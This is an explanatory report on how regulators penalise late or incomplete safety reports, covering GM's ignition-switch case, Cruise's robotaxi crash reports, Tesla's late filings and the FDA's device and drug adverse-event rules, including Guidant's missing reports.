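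A lawsuit uncovered the change of part. In April 2013, a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in Georgia showed the GM engineer X-rays of an early switch and a later one, with visibly different parts inside. The engineer denied knowing of any change. The next day he took two switches apart and saw that the lawyer was right. GM settled the case for $5 million, but waited for an outside expert's conclusions and then for documents from the supplier before it began the recall process.

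Counts of the deaths differ widely. PBS's *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects* (2014) reported 13. By September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15, counting only deaths in crashes where the switch may have helped prevent a front airbag from deploying. PropertyCasualty360 (2015) reported at least 124, the number of death claims GM's compensation fund accepted. KROC News' *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue* reported at least 169.

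Only one of the 15 deaths that GM acknowledged happened after the spring of 2012, so a prompt notice after the salvage-yard tests could have prevented at most one of them. To prevent the others, GM would have had to investigate properly years earlier, and the five-day rule covers that failure only through the "should have known" standard.

### The $35 million penalty

In May 2014, GM admitted breaking the five-day rule and agreed to pay NHTSA $35 million, the maximum at the time and about $16 for each of the 2.19 million vehicles. The law treats each vehicle as a separate violation with a fine of up to $7,000, so without the cap the penalty could have reached $15.3 billion. It also owed $7,000 a day for failing to answer the agency's questions in full by the deadline.

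The other terms of the consent order may have done more to reduce delay. They indefinitely bar GM from postponing a recall meeting because it has not found the exact cause or a remedy. For a year, GM also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue GM's investigators were considering, so NHTSA could learn of a problem before GM had classified it as a defect.

### Why prosecutors turned to fraud law

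Federal prosecutors in Manhattan reached a deferred prosecution agreement with GM in September 2015. They filed two criminal charges and agreed to drop them after three years if GM forfeited $900 million, accepted an independent monitor and met the other conditions. The charges were engaging in a scheme to conceal material facts from a regulator, under the general law on false statements, and wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to cheat people out of money or property.

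Prosecutors needed these general laws because Congress has set no criminal penalty for failing to send NHTSA a defect notice. The U.S. Department of Justice pointed out in the statement of facts that even an "egregious failure" to report a known defect is a federal crime only if the company also breaks another criminal law. The TREAD Act's criminal provision, section 30170, would not have applied, because it covers early-warning reports and other information that NHTSA collects under a separate section of the vehicle-safety law. Consumer-product law is stricter, and executives have gone to prison for reporting late under it.

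The fraud charge partly concerned certified used cars. Between the spring of 2012 and the spring of 2013, dealers sold about 800 of them with the defective switch, while GM assured buyers online that the cars' ignition systems and keys had passed checks. Prosecutors also argued that GM defrauded customers by staying silent when its reassuring statement in 2005 and the five-day rule gave it a duty to speak. Breaking the rule is not itself a crime, but it helped prosecutors support a fraud charge that carries up to 20 years in prison.

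The wire fraud charge also let prosecutors seek a much larger sum, because federal law allows the government to seize the proceeds of wire fraud. The $900 million forfeiture rested on that charge alone. It comes to more than $1.1 million for each of the 800 used cars, so it clearly does not measure what GM earned from selling them. GM agreed not to contest the forfeiture as part of the deal.

For a $500 million recall, adding the forfeiture to the $35 million fine lowers the probability of detection needed to deter concealment from 93.5% to about 35%. But a company that conceals a defect is not certain to face a forfeiture, since prosecutors relied heavily on what GM had told customers and NHTSA. They would have had a weaker case against a company that reported just as late but had made no reassuring statements and had stopped selling the cars.

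Toyota had reached a similar agreement in March 2014, forfeiting $1.2 billion on a single charge of wire fraud. Some of its cars could accelerate unintentionally because a floor mat trapped the accelerator or the pedal itself stuck. After a crash killed four people near San Diego in 2009, Toyota told the public it had dealt with the root cause, although it knew that other models had the mat problem and was hiding the sticking pedals from NHTSA. In 2010 it paid the agency $48.8 million in civil penalties, about 4% of what it later forfeited. GM forfeited less than Toyota, even though prosecutors also charged it with concealment from a regulator. They credited GM for swiftly conducting an internal investigation, volunteering some privileged documents, and compensating victims.

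No individual faced charges in either case, and KROC News reported criticism of the Justice Department over this. One obstacle to charging individuals may have been the way GM divided responsibility. The company had the duty to notify, and no employee could send the notice until the committee of vice presidents had decided that a defect existed. On the day of its agreement, GM also said it would spend $575 million to settle most of the civil lawsuits.

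### Penalties since 2014

NHTSA's recent settlements have larger totals, but the companies pay less than half upfront. They spend another part on their own safety systems and owe the rest only if they break the terms.

| Company and year | Total ($ million) | Paid at once | To be spent on safety measures | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai, 2020 | 140 | 54 | 40 | 46 |
| Kia, 2020 | 70 | 27 | 16 | 27 |
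| Daimler Trucks, 2020 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Ford, 2024 | 165 | 65 | 45 | 55 |

Hyundai and its affiliate Kia settled over recalls of more than 1.6 million vehicles, which NHTSA judged to be late. Metal debris left in the engines during manufacture could block oil flow, wear out a bearing and make the car stall. As at GM, the dispute was over whether the defect was safety-related. Hyundai told NHTSA in 2015 that it did not think so, partly because drivers would hear a knocking noise or see a warning light first. It then recalled the 2011 and 2012 Sonatas but gave 2013 and 2014 models only an extended warranty, until it recalled them too in March 2017. Unlike GM, which had admitted its violation, Hyundai disputed the agency's allegations even as it settled.

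A Hyundai engineer, Kim Gwang-ho, had given NHTSA internal information about the engines in 2016. The agency later paid him about $24 million, or 30% of the $81 million that the two companies had paid up front.

Hyundai had to spend $40 million, of which $25 million was for a test laboratory and $15 million for data analysis. A manufacturer might have wanted both anyway, so this spending was a lighter penalty than a fine of the same size. The deferred $46 million worked like a bond. If Hyundai committed no further material violation, NHTSA would release $11 million after each of the first two years and $24 million after the third. This gave the company more to lose from a new concealment while the order lasted, and an outside auditor reporting directly to NHTSA made concealment harder.

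Daimler's North American truck business agreed to pay $30 million at the end of 2020 to settle an investigation into late recalls that covered about 464,000 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *Daimler to Pay $30M Penalty to End Delayed Truck Safety Recall Probe* (2021). FreightWaves' *Feds fine Daimler Trucks $30M for slow recall reporting* breaks down the penalty. Volvo Group, a truck and bus maker separate from Volvo Cars, agreed to a $130 million penalty in January 2023 after NHTSA (2023) found that it had recalled vehicles late and failed to report deaths and injuries.

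Ford's November 2024 settlement over faulty rearview cameras carried the second-largest civil penalty in NHTSA's history, after the one against Takata over its airbag inflators, Fortune (2024) reported. According to NHTSA, Ford must also review all its recalls from the previous three years to check that they covered enough vehicles, and file new recalls where they did not. That review could reveal defects that the agency doesn't know about.

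### Do penalties bring recalls forward?

Researchers have rarely studied how companies decide on recalls, mainly because they lacked comparable data. In *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) compiled such data from defect notices, which must include a chronology of the events that led to the recall. For 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers between 2009 and 2018, they calculated how long the company took to decide on a recall after becoming aware of the defect. A senior NHTSA official told them that the agency did not hold this information in a form it could analyze.

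In a 2017 study reviewed by Astvansh and colleagues, Eilert and colleagues examined 381 NHTSA investigations and 201 resulting recalls between 1999 and 2012, and found that companies took longer to recall cars with more severe defects. This is roughly what we would expect if severe defects cost more to fix and companies weighed that cost against the penalty for concealment, although severe defects may also take longer to understand. In a 2018 experiment by Ball and colleagues, managers at medical-device firms considered whether they understood a defect's root cause when they decided on a recall. GM's managers were also waiting to understand the root cause in 2012 and 2013.

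Neither study isolated the effect of a penalty, and the results depend heavily on the date from which delay is measured. Eilert and colleagues counted from the day NHTSA opened its investigation and found that Toyota had the shortest average delay, at 214 days. Astvansh and colleagues counted from when the company became aware of the defect and put Toyota's average at 429 days, among the longer ones. Their data span the large settlements of 2014 and 2015 and the tripling of the penalty cap in 2016, so a researcher could compare delays before and after. But the companies report the awareness dates themselves, and larger penalties for delay give them more reason to choose a late date.

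The most visible sign that scrutiny matters is the surge of recalls in 2014, when American recalls covered about 64 million vehicles, roughly twice the previous record. Toyota's forfeiture and the congressional hearings on GM are more likely causes than the higher penalty cap, because other manufacturers could see what might happen to them after a late recall. The cap cannot explain the surge, since it did not apply until 2016. Ordinary fines had not been enough to make GM report its defect on time. The U.S. Department of Transportation counted $124.5 million in penalties for late defect reports in the five years to May 2014, and GM had delayed its notice while its competitors were paying many of them.

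Much of the increase has other explanations. GM alone recalled about 27 million vehicles in the United States as it worked through old cases after the ignition-switch scandal, and several manufacturers recalled cars with Takata airbags, whose defect would have required large recalls in any year. The number of vehicles recalled is also a poor measure of how quickly manufacturers acted. Many of the cars that GM recalled in 2014 were years old, so the total partly reflects how long GM had left known problems unrepaired.

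## Crash reports on automated driving, and Cruise's incomplete account

Vehicle makers send NHTSA early-warning data once a quarter, mostly as counts. In June 2021 the agency began requiring much faster reports on crashes involving driving software. It issued Standing General Order 2021-01 under its existing power to order any person to file reports, so it needed no new law from Congress.

The order applies to companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy, including carmakers, suppliers of driving hardware and software, and operators of driverless fleets. Their duty to report crashes extends to prototypes on public roads. The order covers both automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must keep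 paying attention.

### Which crashes companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road in the United States if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through the end of the crash. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. The reporting deadline depends on the system and the harm.

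| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report on this ground alone |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 or in certain smaller crashes | 15th of the next month | No report |

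The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, which NHTSA defined more broadly than in its early-warning rule. Notice includes information in any form from any source, inside or outside the company, verified or not. The documents Honda's investigators had sought out would therefore count, as would a newspaper article.

The report form has fields for the vehicle's identification number, whether the system was engaged, the worst injury, the damage, the available data, and a written narrative of what happened before, during and after the crash.

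A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with the same cap as for early-warning reports. Daily penalties for a single missing crash report would take almost 14 years to reach that cap.

Before June 2025, companies had one calendar day to report a serious crash and had to file an updated report on the tenth day. Buchalter (2023), a law firm advising companies on the order, stressed that the duty applied even if their information was incomplete. The 2025 amendment extended the first deadline to five days and dropped the ten-day report. A company must now update its report only after a month in which it receives materially new information. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the new administration kept the order's basic structure, despite speculation that it would repeal the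 order, while significantly easing some duties. NHTSA described the same deadlines in May 2026, and the order is due to run until April 2028.

The extra four days probably do little harm, since they give a company time to find out what happened. Dropping the ten-day report may matter more, because that report required the company to revisit its first account on a fixed date, even if nobody there thought there was anything new to say.

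### The San Francisco crash

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, had been charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped with her underneath. According to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024), the car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and severely injuring her.

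The fullest account of the next few hours is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise executives spent much of the night trying to correct this, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". They had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Cruise's press statement, posted at 12:53 a.m., left out the dragging because its drafters did not yet know about it.

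At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues in an online incident channel that the car had moved again after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the car dragging her. More than 100 employees, including some who later briefed officials, knew about the dragging before Cruise's briefings began that day.

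### What officials saw and read

Cruise planned to play the full video at each briefing and answer questions, but not to point out the dragging. On a video call with NHTSA, its employees described the crash but left out the dragging, and a technical fault stopped the relevant part of the video from playing. Cruise sent the agency a copy of the full video later that day, before it filed its one-day report.

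The report's narrative ended when the car first stopped, so it left out the dragging. The ten-day report, which Cruise filed on October 11, left it out too. According to NHTSA, the first report under the order to describe the dragging was an update Cruise filed on November 3.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said the video it saw on October 3 ended before the dragging. Cruise employees said they had played the full version. Quinn Emanuel's forensic review could not establish which video they had used, and a poor internet connection may have interrupted the playback. San Francisco's police, fire and transportation departments saw the full video without interruption and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Reporters saw only a clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

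The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars in California.

The omission was unusually easy to detect because NHTSA had the video from the first day and could compare it with the written report, and other agencies had heard a fuller account than the DMV had. The case is weaker evidence about what happens when a company also withholds the video.

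### Poor process or intent to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had tried to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The best evidence for this view is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, which a company trying to hide the dragging from the agency would be very unlikely to do.

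But a bad internet connection cannot explain the omission in the written reports. The form specifically asked for details of what happened after the crash, and Cruise left out the most important one in two reports eight days apart. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

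These conclusions can be reconciled, because a company can try to influence an investigation without hoping to keep a fact secret forever. Cruise may have wanted officials to concentrate on the Nissan, even though it expected them to see the dragging in the video. At 1:22 a.m. its head of government affairs had suggested showing regulators a clip that would "establish clear fault of human driver", and then the full scene. He wrote this before the message about the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise used the clip in the briefings. Still, the written reports put much the same emphasis on the Nissan. Poor process seems a good explanation for the failed briefings, but not for the reports.

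Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators. Some contractors who had been at the scene did not reply, or declined to talk after losing their jobs. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), an expert on the law of automated driving, pointed out that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions and barely covers Cruise's dealings with GM.

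By 2:23 a.m., Cruise staff had uploaded photographs and videos from the scene, some showing a trail of blood, to a database. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onward. It recorded who had opened it but not which files they had viewed, so investigators could not tell from its records whether a particular employee had seen the evidence.

### The fines and the permit

The authorities imposed four main sanctions on Cruise over its handling of the crash.

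| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of the driverless permit |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 settlement |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of supervision |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The utilities commission, which regulates paid passenger services in California, had accused Cruise of giving it incomplete information and making misleading public comments about their dealings. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise could be fined $1.5 million and had offered to pay $75,000.

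NHTSA did not explain in the consent order how it arrived at the $1.5 million penalty. By November 3, the one-day report had been incomplete for 31 days and the ten-day report for 23. At the current daily maximum, the penalty for those 54 days would come to $1,505,196. The match may be a coincidence, because the daily maximum was lower in 2023 and the order also settled any claims over Cruise's other crash reports. But the calculation shows that the daily penalty is little threat to a company that corrects a false report within a month.

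The order also required Cruise to report to NHTSA every 90 days on the miles its cars had driven in each zip code, their software updates, known traffic violations, and the safety measures it used to decide whether to expand or shrink its service. Cruise had to meet with the agency every quarter, with GM present. It had already reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

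Prosecutors credited Cruise with cooperating, publishing its internal investigation, and parting with the employees responsible. In return for deferred prosecution, Cruise agreed to set up a safety compliance program and report on it each year.

The three payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company backed by GM. Losing the permit did Cruise far more damage. It stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update (Chapman, Associated Press, 2024). According to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), the chief executive and other senior executives resigned. Cruise also cut about a quarter of its staff. GM's president, Mark Reuss, said it would take years to regain the public's trust in the technology (GM Authority, 2024).

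Suspending a permit has advantages over a fine. The DMV acted 22 days after the crash, while NHTSA took almost a year to impose its penalty. A suspension also costs a company more when the business it halts is worth more. NHTSA can't do the same to ordinary carmakers, which do not need a federal license to sell cars.

But the threat of suspension deters concealment only if an honest company is likely to keep its permit, or at least to recover it sooner. The DMV had also said that Cruise's cars were a danger to the public. If the DMV would have suspended the permit over the dragging alone, Cruise had little to gain from reporting it promptly. A regulator that wants full reports has to treat companies that disclose everything about a terrible crash visibly better than companies that leave out the worst part.

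### Did the omission close Cruise?

In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. By April 2025 Cruise was no longer on NHTSA's list of companies covered by the crash-reporting order.

The omission probably contributed to the closure, but it is hard to call it the main cause. Partly because of it, Cruise lost its permit, its leadership and more than a year of paid driverless service, while its rival Waymo kept operating in San Francisco. That delay made an expensive business harder to justify. The omission also gave GM a reason to doubt what Cruise's managers told outsiders, though GM did not mention this when it announced the closure.

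Cruise would have had other problems even if it had told everyone on October 3 about the dragging. Its software had failed to recognize a person under the car, and all its cars needed an update. Regulators were already worried, and in August 2023 Cruise had agreed to the DMV's request to halve its San Francisco fleet after several incidents, including a collision with a fire truck. If Cruise had been fully candid, it might have returned to the road sooner, but GM would still have faced years of losses and could still have decided that robotaxis cost too much.

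### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA's concern about Tesla was mainly that its reports were late, whereas Cruise's had been on time but incomplete. On August 19, 2025, the agency opened an inquiry into reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 of them. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had sent many of the reports in a single batch and blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

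NHTSA found the delays by reviewing the reports, which list both the crash date and the filing date. Such a review cannot detect crashes that were never reported. In a September 25 letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA said it had received information about crashes that customers had raised with Tesla but that Tesla might not have reported. NHTSA wrote again on October 10 to ask why Tesla had not reported a crash that the press said had killed four people. It also asked whether the company had finished checking older data that its systems had failed to search properly.

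Whether Tesla reported crashes late depends largely on when it had notice of them. If a car failed to transmit its crash data, Tesla may have had no way of knowing about the crash until somebody complained. If the data reached Tesla's servers but its software did not flag them, NHTSA has a good argument that Tesla had "received" the information and the deadline had begun. Otherwise, a company could delay its reports by neglecting the system that finds crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla for the date of notice for each report and a history of system outages. Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025, and the agency has announced no penalty so far.

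Tesla has continued to file reports. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, the most for any month, including four fatal ones that the public had not connected to Tesla's software. A rising count can reflect heavier use as well as worse performance, and a report does not establish that the software caused the crash. In November Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more deadly crashes and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records. (FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system.)

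The order lets a company ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating under the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA can still read all three. But witnesses, victims and local officials cannot compare a confidential narrative with what they saw, and they may be the only people who could tell that it left something out.

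## Adverse-event reports on medical devices and drugs

NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires a company to report only after a crash. Makers of medical devices must also report some failures that hurt nobody. They report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices and drugs in the United States. Drug makers must file separate reports with the FDA, with a shorter deadline for the most urgent ones.

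Both duties cover adverse events, meaning any death, injury or other harm to a patient after using a product, whether or not the product caused it. The cause is often harder to establish than in a car crash, because most patients were already ill. If a man with heart disease dies a week after an operation, his doctors may never learn whether the implant, the surgery or the disease killed him. A company that had to report only harm its product had caused could usually find another explanation, so the FDA asks for reports even when the product is only suspected.

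### Failures that hurt nobody

The device rules are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the federal regulations. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report after it receives information, from any source, that "reasonably suggests" one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. eCFR's *Medical Device Reporting* (2024) defines a serious injury as one that threatens the patient's life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. It also counts user error as a way for a device to contribute, so a manufacturer must report a death even if it happened because a nurse pressed the wrong button.

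The same deadline applies to a malfunction if a repeat, in that device or a similar one the manufacturer sells, would be "likely" to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. If an infusion pump delivers a drug at ten times the set rate and a nurse switches it off before the patient is harmed, the manufacturer must still report the near miss because the same fault could harm the next patient. NHTSA also learns of some near misses through carmakers' counts of complaints and warranty claims, but a device maker ordinarily has to describe each one.

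The word "likely" is hard to apply, because two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a pump with a frozen display would be likely to seriously injure someone if the display froze again. The manufacturer does not have to report if a person qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that serious harm was unlikely. The manufacturer must keep the information that person relied on, and FDA staff may inspect and copy it.

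### When a manufacturer becomes aware

For the 30-day report, a device manufacturer "becomes aware" of an event as soon as any employee has information that reasonably suggests it happened. If a sales representative sees a device jam in an operating room, for example, the 30 days start then. The manufacturer therefore can't delay the deadline by waiting for a committee to classify the problem, as General Motors did with its ignition switch.

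The reporting deadline shortens to five working days when an event calls for action, beyond routine maintenance, to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". The five days begin only when the information reaches someone who handles adverse-event reports or who supervises staff with regulatory, scientific or technical duties. A trend in the data can start this period even if no single case is alarming. The FDA can also make a written demand for five-day reports. According to the eCFR, the manufacturer must then report every later event of the same kind within five working days, for the period the demand specifies.

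The rules also limit a manufacturer's ability to avoid learning about an event. Its report must include whatever it could learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device, and it must investigate the cause of each event. If the report is incomplete, the manufacturer has to explain why and describe its efforts to get the missing information. Honda left out documents that its own investigators had sought, whereas a device maker must both seek the information and report what it finds. But this duty begins only after something has gone wrong, so it does little about a company that avoided testing the product before sale.

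### Records, hospitals and the no-admission rule

A manufacturer must keep its file on an event for two years or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records* (MDR stands for medical device report) also requires the file to document how the company decided whether the event was reportable. Under a separate eCFR rule, a company that corrects a device or removes it from the market without telling the FDA must justify the decision in writing, have a designated person review it, and keep the record for two years beyond the device's expected life.

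These files help prove concealment because an inspector can ask why a complaint was never reported. Having no reason on file is itself a breach. The retention rule is weak for products with short lives. A device maker must keep the file on an implant designed to last 15 years for all 15, but may discard the file on a disposable catheter after two. Vehicle makers must now keep malfunction records for ten years.

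Hospitals must also report a death that a device may have contributed to, both to the FDA and to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer and send the FDA an annual summary. A manufacturer that hides a death therefore risks being exposed by the hospital's report. But hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and doctors' offices do not have to report at all. Concealment is therefore probably hardest to detect for near misses. In practice, manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

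The FDA tries to make companies less afraid of reporting by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its employees caused the event. A company may report a death and deny in the same document that its product was responsible. This rule makes concealment less profitable by removing some of the risk of reporting, but not all of it. The FDA can publish the report after removing trade secrets and patients' personal details, and an injured patient's lawyer can use it as a lead. The rule probably helps most with a single event whose cause is unclear. It helps little when a company has several hundred reports of the same failure, because the number of reports is itself evidence.

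### The 15-day alert for drugs

For drugs, the trigger for reporting is instead a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires the company that holds a drug's approval to report any such reaction within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. The company must then investigate and send any new information within another 15 days. These duties also cover cases abroad and case reports in medical journals.

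A reaction is serious if it results in death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if it might need treatment to prevent one of these. It is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer form, even if the company's scientists predicted it. For example, if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue dies, the company must send an alert.

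Everything else goes into periodic reports, which the company files every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. Once a serious reaction is on the label, the company no longer has to report it urgently. If a patient dies of a listed side effect of an older drug just after the annual cutoff, the FDA may not hear about it for about 14 months, because the company has 60 days to file after the year ends. The FDA could take that long to learn that a known reaction had suddenly become more common.

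The drug rule also treats near misses differently. A reaction counts as life-threatening only if it put the patient at immediate risk of death as it actually occurred, not if it might have killed in a more severe form. For devices, the FDA considers what would happen if the failure recurred. The difference makes some sense, since a pump that fails once may have a fault shared by thousands of identical pumps, while a mild rash in one patient is weaker evidence of what will happen to another.

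The duty to report on suspicion has one important exception. When the reaction occurs in a study of a drug already on the market, the company must send an alert only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. This keeps the FDA from receiving a large number of reports about illnesses that many trial patients would have had anyway. It also lets the company make a judgment about cause that the rest of the rule does not leave to it.

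Companies must keep records of every adverse event they know about, including raw data and correspondence, for ten years. The drug rule has the same no-admission provision as the device rule.

### From warning letters to prosecution

The FDA usually starts with a warning letter, which it publishes. The letter lists the violations and asks the company to correct them, but carries no fine. If the company doesn't correct them, the government can ask a court to seize the products or to issue an injunction, an order that can require changes at the company or halt its sales.

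For devices, the FDA can also seek civil penalties. Congress originally capped these at $15,000 per violation and $1 million for all violations in one proceeding, and inflation adjustments have since raised both caps. The penalties are still small compared with a recall that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Criminal law is a more serious threat. A device is "misbranded" if its maker fails to supply legally required reports, and shipping a misbranded device is a crime. Prosecutors had no such provision to use against General Motors. The crime is a misdemeanor even without proof of intent, and a felony if there was intent to defraud or mislead.

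If a drug maker fails to keep records or file reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval and end its sales. This penalty is similar in form to California's suspension of Cruise's robotaxi permit, and for a successful drug it would cost far more than any fine. But patients, unlike robotaxi passengers, may have no good substitute, so companies have reason to doubt that the FDA would withdraw an effective drug over late reports.

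### Guidant's 2,628 missing reports

The best test of the device rules was the case of EndoVascular Technologies, a Menlo Park, California, subsidiary of the medical-device company Guidant. It made the Ancure Endograft System, which surgeons used to treat aneurysms, or dangerous bulges, in the abdominal aorta. A delivery system carried the graft through the patient's blood vessels, avoiding open surgery. The FDA approved the device in September 1999.

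The delivery system sometimes became stuck inside the patient. The surgeon might then have to open the abdomen and cut into the aorta to remove the system, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (2003). Surgeons call this a conversion, and the company had to report each one to the FDA.

Sales representatives tried to avoid conversions by teaching surgeons another way to free the device, a method one of them had helped develop. It involved breaking the handle and pulling out the catheters inside one at a time. The company had not tested the method, trained anyone in it or asked the FDA to approve it. After a patient died in an operation in which the surgeon had used the method, a group of employees concluded that the FDA had to know. The company did not tell the agency, and its representatives continued to describe the method to surgeons during operations.

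Under a narrower reporting duty, this behavior would have avoided a report, because a case in which the device came free did not count as a conversion to open surgery. But the malfunction trigger still applied, since a delivery system that jams in the aorta is likely to cause serious injury if it jams again, however the surgeon removes it.

EndoVascular filed 172 reports in about a year and a half and later admitted that it should have filed another 2,628. It had sold 7,632 devices, so the FDA had seen about one report for every 44 devices when the true figure was more than one for every three. The unreported incidents included 12 deaths and 57 conversions, which together account for less than 3% of the missing reports. Some of the rest may have involved other serious injuries, but most were probably malfunctions that surgeons had managed to correct. Without a near-miss duty, the company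 could legally have left most of the incidents unreported.

The company knew about the failures. As a condition of approval, the FDA had required a company representative in the operating room for every procedure, and staff repeatedly tabulated the failures and sent the results to company officials. That requirement did more than the reporting deadline to establish what the company knew, but it did not get the information to the FDA.

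The FDA nearly found out on its own in July 2000, when an inspector visited the company's Menlo Park headquarters and asked for all the complaints about one type of malfunction. The company gave him a list of 55, though it knew there had been hundreds. He had no independent count to check the list against.

Three months later, seven employees wrote to the FDA anonymously. An investigation that the company authorized confirmed some of their claims, and in March 2001 EndoVascular told the agency about the missing reports and stopped selling the device. The device returned to the market in August 2001 with new warnings and instructions, California Healthline's *Guidant Signs Agreement as Last Step of Justice Department Settlement* reported. An FBI official later credited much of the investigation's success to the seven employees.

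On June 12, 2003, EndoVascular pleaded guilty to ten felonies, nine for shipping misbranded devices and one for lying to the inspector. It agreed to pay $92.4 million, of which $49 million settled claims that its conduct had caused Medicare, Medicaid and the veterans' health program to pay for the devices. Because the government was a large customer, it had a second way to make concealment expensive. The total came to about $35,000 for each missing report. Honda later paid about $20,000 for each missing claim, without a criminal conviction.

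Guidant and its subsidiary also accepted a corporate integrity agreement, a set of compliance duties under government supervision. Days after the plea, Guidant said it would stop making the device, according to *Aortic Abdominal Graft Production to End*.

The penalty may have improved the seven employees' reputation more than it changed Guidant's habits. In 2010 Guidant, by then a subsidiary of Boston Scientific, pleaded guilty again, over implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart back into rhythm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it admitted making a false statement to the FDA about one model and failing to tell the agency that it had corrected another to reduce a health risk. The department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* records that the court imposed a criminal penalty of more than $296 million and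 three years' probation.

### How often device reports are late

Guidant is an extreme case. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examines ordinary practice, using the 4,432,548 reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. Nearly two-thirds of the reports concerned malfunctions. For each report, the paper compares the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results.

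| Time from notice to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports were late, two-thirds of them by more than five months. BMJ Group said more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure includes reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (2025) quotes the study's more careful description of these reports as "not demonstrably submitted" by the deadline. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late.

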